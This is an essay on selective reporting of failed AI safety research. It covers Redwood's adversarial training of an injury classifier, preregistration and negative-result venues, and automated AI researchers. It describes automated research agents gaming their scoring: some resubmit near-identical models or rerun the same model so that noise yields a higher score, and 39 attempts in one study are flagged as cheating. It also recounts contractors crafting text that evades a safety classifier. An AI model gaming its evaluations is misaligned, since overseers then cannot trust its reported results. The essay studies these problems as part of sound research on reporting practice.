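Redwood Research's project concerned failures so serious that even one would be too many. Its researchers used *adversarial training*, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and the developers add those inputs to its training data. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A text generator was given three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth that didn't introduce an injury. A classifier rejected any proposed sentence that seemed to describe one. The goal was a system that, as far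 as the team could tell, never introduced an injury.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages about injuries that it would miss. To help them, the researchers built a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers then trained the classifier on the successful attacks and repeated the process. After training, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

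The researchers also tested the classifier on about 100,000 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The final classifier missed two of these, and so did the classifier with no adversarial training. Both therefore reduced the rate of injuries from 2.4 percent to about 0.002 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from setting a very strict threshold, which made the filter reject more than half of the sentences the generator proposed. (Raters thought the remaining sentences were about as good as unfiltered ones.) The test showed no benefit from adversarial training, though the counts are too small to rule out a modest one.

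Redwood first announced these results in a blog post on 5 May 2022 and presented them as progress towards safer AI. In the comments, one reader asked whether the project had worked, since it had only doubled the time needed to find a failure. A team member replied that they had made real progress but had hoped for more. Another commenter congratulated the team on reducing failures a thousandfold, which suggests that the post had not made clear how little of the reduction came from adversarial training.

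On 17 September, Daniel Ziegler published a correction on behalf of the Redwood Research team, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. "We think the tone of our original blog post was too positive," the team wrote, and said it regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved. It also added a note at the top of the original post.

The correction included a failure that one researcher had found after the paper came out, in about 40 minutes of work. He had used the team's tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and the man died instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.1 percent chance of describing an injury, which was low enough to let it through.

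Redwood did not present the project as a negative result about adversarial training, because its own choices might have caused the failure. It had asked contractors to make injuries as hard to detect as possible, and they mostly submitted ambiguous cases, so the classifier trained on few blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its final tools. The task was also a poor stand-in for the danger, since a small classifier could miss an injury because it didn't understand the story. Redwood was more worried about capable systems that understand what they are doing.

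Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare disasters. Its next step was to study simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which would allow many more rounds of attack and retraining. But according to an outside critique published in March 2023, Redwood appeared to have largely dropped the project by then.

### What other people could do with the failures

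The debate failures gave other researchers something specific to change. Theorists who read *Debate update* could try to design rules under which an honest debater didn't need to find the flaw. Experimenters who read the two papers by Parrish and colleagues could ask whether the judges had too much information or the debaters had too little time to respond.

It is less clear that publication caused the 2023 redesign. Samuel Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar worked on both the two-turn study and the study by Michael and colleagues, so that group would have known about the null results anyway. Publication mattered more to outsiders. Without the earlier papers, they would have seen the 84 percent result but might not have realised that debate had failed when judges could read the story themselves.

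Redwood's correction was useful in a different way. Other teams could learn from it which mistakes to avoid, and they could test their own classifiers on its example. One reader promptly tried the exploding-eyes sentence on GPT-3, a much larger model. But the correction didn't settle whether adversarial training would work if someone did it better, and Redwood didn't immediately find out because it switched to simpler tasks.

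The correction took about four and a half months. Until then, readers had only the more favourable account and any doubts raised in the comments. Parrish and colleagues followed their first null result with a second in six months, and a redesigned experiment appeared about a year after that. A theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments took roughly five years. These dates don't show how long the teams knew about their failures before publishing them, which is the delay that matters most to someone about to repeat the work.

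Redwood's admission doesn't seem to have hurt its reputation among forum readers. One later praised the team for not always trying to present its research in a positive light, and thought it had avoided similar mistakes since. That is only one reader's view, and an embarrassing post would probably harm a well-known organisation less than it would harm a student looking for a first job.

### Why published failures are a selected sample

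These cases make failure look productive. Debate researchers kept finding new things to try, and Redwood learned how it might run a better project. But teams have more reason to publish a failure when they can explain what went wrong or suggest what to do next. If half of all failed projects suggested a useful next step, and teams published 40 percent of those but only 5 percent of the rest, then 89 percent of published failures would suggest a next step. A reader who saw only published failures would greatly overestimate how often a failed project advances an agenda.

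Earlier success also affects which failures become public. Redwood had a misleading post to correct, as did Kantamneni and Engels after their first post on SAE probes. If either team had found the problem before publishing anything, it could have dropped the project without misleading anyone. Failures can also become public as part of a later success. Kenton and colleagues described their overpowering critic in a paper about how well debate worked once they had given the critic a word limit. If the limit had failed too, they might not have had a paper to mention the problem in.

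The best-known accounts also come from unusual organisations. Google DeepMind and MIRI had established reputations and secure funding when they wrote about their failures, and Redwood was already prominent. Small teams with uncertain funding may fail for different reasons, such as too little computing power or supervision, and lessons drawn from published cases would underrepresent those reasons. Published cases can show that public failures are sometimes useful, but not how often failed agendas improve, or how many teams tried debate or adversarial training and gave up without reporting it.

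## Ways to get failures on the record

A remedy can help by revealing how many attempts were made, which lets outsiders correct for many of the failures that nobody wrote up. It can also help by making failures easier or more rewarding to write up. Few proposals do both, and most trials so far have taken place outside AI safety.

### Registering experiments in advance

The most direct way to count attempts is to record each experiment before anyone knows the result. Aaron Scher considered doing this for safety research in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their protocols to a registry, ideally linked to a venue that guaranteed publication whatever the outcome, as journals do with registered reports. Scher hoped this would stop teams from repeating one another's failures. He also thought automated researchers might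 one day combine thousands of small negative results that no person had time to read.

Scher had several objections to his own idea. A failed attempt by an incompetent team is almost no evidence about a method, so the registry would need reviewers to enforce a standard, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Researchers might not bother to write for a venue their colleagues didn't respect. The registry would also need support from many researchers, and it would miss private work.

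Scher also worried about dangerous research. If the registry left it out, a novice could find it by looking for gaps, though he suspected that the same objection would apply to any clear overview of the field. Researchers who registered an experiment and then found something dangerous would have a harder problem. They shouldn't have to publish it, but other people might infer from their silence that there was something to find.

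Scher concluded that the full scheme didn't seem like "a very good idea", given its costs and its chances of success. He suggested that respected researchers could instead argue publicly for publishing negative results, and that funders could offer small grants for writing them up. If a funder pays $52,000 for six months of research, two more weeks for the write-up would cost $4,000 at the same rate. But neither alternative would reveal how many projects a group had attempted.

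A registry might also miss failures, because researchers can easily run many safety experiments before registering them. Suppose a team tests every idea privately and registers only those that work the first time. At the success rates in the earlier worked example, the registry would omit half of the attempts in a sound agenda and four in five in an unsound one. TESS avoided this problem because researchers had to apply to it for their respondents. In AI safety, the nearest equivalents are organisations that award grants, fellowships or large amounts of computing time. They could log each project when they approve it, although they would still miss most research inside companies.

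### Trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried reviewing papers before the results exist. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers of a 2020 workshop argued that the field rewarded high benchmark scores so heavily that authors left out negative results, and other groups unknowingly repeated the same experiments. They held a second workshop in 2021. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, reviewers judged the experimental protocol and the arguments for it instead of comparing scores.

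The first workshop produced a volume of proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). According to its abstract, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021) summarizes the positive and negative results from earlier papers, but the abstract gives no numbers. The workshops show that some machine-learning researchers will submit a plan for review, but not how often those plans failed or whether researchers would register work they could easily publish elsewhere. Neither workshop was specifically about safety.

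A more recent proposal is closer to safety research. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, ICML 2026) calls for preregistering studies that use AI agents as participants. These experiments cost little to run, and researchers can vary the set-up and scoring in many ways, so they can easily keep trying until they get an interesting result. The same is true of tests for scheming, and registering those tests would show readers how many scenarios a team had tried.

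### Informal progress updates

Teams can report failures with less work by keeping the write-ups short. While Google DeepMind's interpretability team was still trying to scale up SAEs, it posted a collection of short pieces that didn't meet its standard for a paper, including small investigations, replications and negative results. It was following the example of Anthropic's monthly interpretability updates.

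One piece concerned "dead" features, which never become active and so waste part of an SAE. Anthropic had suggested reducing their number with a change to SAE training called ghost grads. The DeepMind team found that this worked less well than the existing remedy of resetting the dead features. When the team scaled the new training term by the proportion of features that were dead, ghost grads became competitive, but not good enough to justify switching. The team also tried several of Anthropic's other suggestions and adopted only one setting. Another piece described two kinds of toy model that had proved poorly suited to studying SAEs.

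Few of these findings would have been enough for a paper, but they could save another SAE team some work. Anthropic had also released its suggestions informally, so the two groups could respond to each other without waiting for a journal or conference.

The drawback is weaker checking. The DeepMind team expected some of its findings to be wrong and asked readers to treat them like an idea from a colleague at a lab meeting. For example, if the team had posted only its first result on ghost grads, readers might have dismissed a method that needed only a small correction. Comments can catch such mistakes, but *An alignment journal features and policies* argues that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review online.

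Progress updates don't show how many things a team tried, because teams choose the items they expect readers to find interesting. A team could fix this by ending each update with a one-line entry for everything else it had tried since the last update.

### Venues for negative results

Researchers who want some formal credit for failures can submit them to specialised workshops. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* covers machine learning in general. Its 2021 edition invited unexpected negative results that the authors could explain, along with "stuck" papers about elegant ideas that hadn't worked out (ICBINB, 2021). The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (*Program*, 2021) covers language processing and has listed an edition every year from 2020 to 2025, which suggests a steady, if specialised, supply of authors and readers.

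Asking authors to explain a negative result keeps out careless work, but it also excludes many honest failures, such as those where a team can't tell whether its idea or its code was at fault. These workshops give researchers more reason to write up some failures, but they don't show how many others there were.

Interest in this kind of venue can also fade or shift. A workshop series on retrospectives, in which researchers look back at earlier work, ran at NeurIPS in 2019 and ICML in 2020. The next edition, ML-RSA (2020), shifted its main focus to surveys and meta-analyses but still accepted retrospectives.

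*An alignment journal coming soon* announced plans in 2026 for a journal that would rapidly peer-review foundational alignment research. The journal would pay reviewers, name them publicly and publish abstracts they write. Payment would partly address Scher's concern about reviewers' time, and a respected journal could make a careful negative result more useful to someone applying for jobs.

The journal probably won't solve selective reporting by itself. Jess Riedel, who answered readers' questions about the plans, pointed out that the problem goes beyond journals unfairly rejecting negative results. He thought journals would have to require preregistration to prevent it, which is difficult unless they act together. A new journal that imposed the rule alone might lose papers to others.

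### Closing reports and stopping criteria

A funder could find out what happened to the projects it paid for by holding back a small final payment until the researcher submits a closing report. The report would list every project begun under the grant, including any that replaced the original plan, so the funder would know how many were attempted.

The funder would have to publish at least the totals for outsiders to benefit. It might report that researchers working on one agenda had begun 40 projects, of which 12 were published, 20 were abandoned and eight were still running. This would reveal almost nothing about dangerous methods. In a very small agenda, however, readers could guess whose projects had failed, so the funder might have to combine several years of results.

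Researchers will leave failures out of a closing report if they think reporting them will hurt their chances of another grant. They can also describe a failed project as preparation for a successful one. To prevent both, the funder would have to define in advance what counts as a project and judge the report on whether it is complete. Safety funders don't seem to have published how many of their grants end in failure, so it is hard to tell how many funders already collect this information privately.

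Stopping criteria help earlier, before a team becomes attached to the work. For instance, a team might decide to end an agenda if no more than one of its first five projects succeeded. At the success rates in the worked example, this rule would end 74 percent of unsound agendas and 19 percent of sound ones. If another 40 percent of projects failed for technical reasons, it would end 89 percent of unsound agendas but also 53 percent of sound ones.

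The team should therefore write down, before seeing the scores, which failures won't count. For example, it could exclude a project if the code also fails to reproduce a known result. If the team decides afterward, it can excuse every failure and never reach the limit.

Written criteria also make a failure easier to report, because the team can say which condition it met instead of making a new argument for giving up. But a team can quietly change a private rule, so it should give its funder a dated copy or post one publicly. Nobody seems to have tested whether such criteria, or the DeepMind team's two-week limit on exploration, change what safety teams do.

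### Searching recorded failures with language models

Lee argues that language models have made it more worthwhile to publish failed experiments. In his account, leaving them unpublished was once a sensible response to limited reading time, because finding the record of a failed experiment could take more effort than repeating it. A language model can now search many more records in much less time.

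Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes 520 hours and a thorough search for earlier failures takes 26. The search is worth doing only if it has at least a 5 percent chance of stopping the project. If a language model reduces the search to one hour, a chance of about 0.2 percent is enough. Records of obscure failures then become much more useful, but researchers still have to write them.

In his paper, Lee argues for this claim but acknowledges that he doesn't test it empirically. He proposes an experiment but has not run it. Language models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from their starting details, and he would check whether information about related failures improves the predictions. The closest evidence he cites comes from chemistry, where other researchers improved a model's predictions by including failed reactions in its training. That suggests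 failure data can be informative, but it doesn't show that AI safety researchers would find the right report or act on it.

Easier search could also encourage people to publish more than anyone can check. Lee warns that a large number of low-effort reports might be worse than the current lack of reports. Language models can write such reports as easily as they can search them, so readers would need some way to recognise competent attempts.

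### Automated researchers and a biased record

Chauhan (2026) warns in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that propose and run experiments will inherit the gaps in the published record. Suppose someone asks such a system for ways to improve self-control. It could find many older psychology papers supporting ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited resource. If it missed a later study in which many laboratories found little support for the idea, it could propose another experiment based on it, even if all the facts and citations it used were real.

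Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, he uses 92 percent and 36 percent, a gap of 56 percentage points. These are rough estimates, and studies also fail to replicate for reasons other than missing null results, such as flawed methods and chance.

Chauhan then estimates that an automated research system could amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18. This number comes from multiplying three assumed factors:

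$$1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18.$$

The factors represent a preference for positive evidence when the system searches the literature, summarises it and evaluates new ideas. Chauhan based them loosely on studies of related biases but did not measure them in a working system. He also required each factor to be at least 1, so the calculation could never show a system reducing the bias. The calculation illustrates how small biases might combine, but it isn't evidence that they do.

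Some of the evidence he cites is more direct, though it concerns retracted papers instead of missing ones. In one study, ChatGPT-4o-mini assessed 217 papers that had been retracted or raised similar concerns, and none of its 6,510 assessments mentioned these problems. This is also a problem for Lee's argument, because a model may overlook a correction that has already been published.

Chauhan proposes databases in which each null result has a machine-readable record of the hypothesis, protocol, outcome and uncertainty. Chauhan also proposes that developers disclose what share of the claims available to their systems are negative. That share would be useful to know, but it doesn't measure how many attempts were made, so a collection in which 8 percent of claims are negative could still omit most of the failures in its field.

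### When AI systems run the experiments

Automated research could produce unreported failures much faster than people do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring.

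The system includes a form of preregistration. Before training, an agent must describe its method, its reasons and its data in a "mini-paper" without results. The system freezes this description and later posts the score alongside it, so the agent can't invent a new rationale after seeing the outcome. A monitor compares the description with the code. Agents share their results on a forum, which is close to what Scher wanted from a registry. Keeping these records takes very little human effort.

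Chen and colleagues report much more about their failures than most papers do. For each kind of misbehaviour, they plot the score of every proposed method, including those they rejected for damaging the model's general abilities. They also give the number of methods in each chart, which ranges from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy.

These counts help readers interpret the best scores because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top-scoring one would appear about eight points better than it was. The researchers therefore also tested leading methods in ways the agents had not been optimising for, and the improvements largely held up.

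Readers learn less about the methods that failed. The study sorts 1,601 methods by technique and type of data and prints a few mini-papers, but it doesn't list each unsuccessful method with its score. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes the release as the research system. Neither account says the release includes the mini-papers for failed methods. Someone considering a technique can see roughly how often the agents tried it, but may not be able to find out how a similar version performed.

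The agents made more attempts than the 1,601 methods. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, they proposed 1,188 methods, but the researchers' system trained and scored only 453 of them. Chen and colleagues disclose both numbers, but a reader who knew only the main total would miss them.

The study also offers some evidence on Chauhan's warning. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods followed one published technique, so the agents clearly relied on the existing literature. On two other problems, though, they changed their main approach when another performed better. When Chen and colleagues kept agents working on sycophancy from seeing one another's results, the best method closed 17.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3 percent in the full system. Sharing may have helped, but each figure comes from a single run, and the forum contained successes as well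 as failures.

An attempt count is also less informative when many attempts are nearly identical. A research group at Arcadia Impact ran its own automated projects and described them in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Four to six Claude agents typically produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. One agent submitted more than ten near-copies in a row so that random variation might give one a high score. In another run, about 150 submissions made only superficial changes to a document. The agents' descriptions became harder to understand as a run went on.

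Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in their system. They identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score. A human team can do this without leaving any trace, but here the researchers could search complete logs. Automated research could therefore document its failures better than human research does, if developers keep the logs, group near-copies together and publish the result. Arcadia Impact plans to release its system and has asked other teams to share their logs.

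### A minimal failure report

A useful report of a failed project can fit on one page. The entries below describe an invented project.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Detect when a chat model agrees with a user's factual mistake |
| What was tried | Probes using 1, 5 and 20 SAE features, on two layers of one small model |
| Baselines | A linear probe scored 0.93 on new questions; the best SAE probe scored 0.81 |
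| Effort spent | One person for three months; third of four projects begun in this agenda, two of the others unpublished |
| Likely cause of failure | Probably the SAE, which mixed agreement with politeness; the same code reproduced a published probing result |
| What would reopen the question | An SAE trained on conversations that has separate features for agreement and politeness |

A report of a failed project should state its aim in the words that someone planning the same project would search for. Chauhan suggests that searching for a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it, because reports of null results often use different language. Naming both the method and the task in the title would help, especially if the title also makes clear that the method failed.

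The entry on effort gives part of the attempt count and helps readers judge how seriously to take the failure. A failure after three months of work with a strong baseline is better evidence than one after an afternoon with default settings. The successful check on the code also partly meets Scher's standard of competence, although it can't rule out every mistake.

The stated cause of the failure can be a guess, as long as the report labels it as one. A one-page report that takes a day to write saves time overall if it has more than about a one in 65 chance of keeping another team from spending three months on the same attempt.

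The last entry keeps readers from treating one failure as the end of an agenda. If someone later trains an SAE on conversations and finds separate features for agreement and politeness, they will know that the experiment is worth repeating and that it has to beat the linear probe's score of 0.93.
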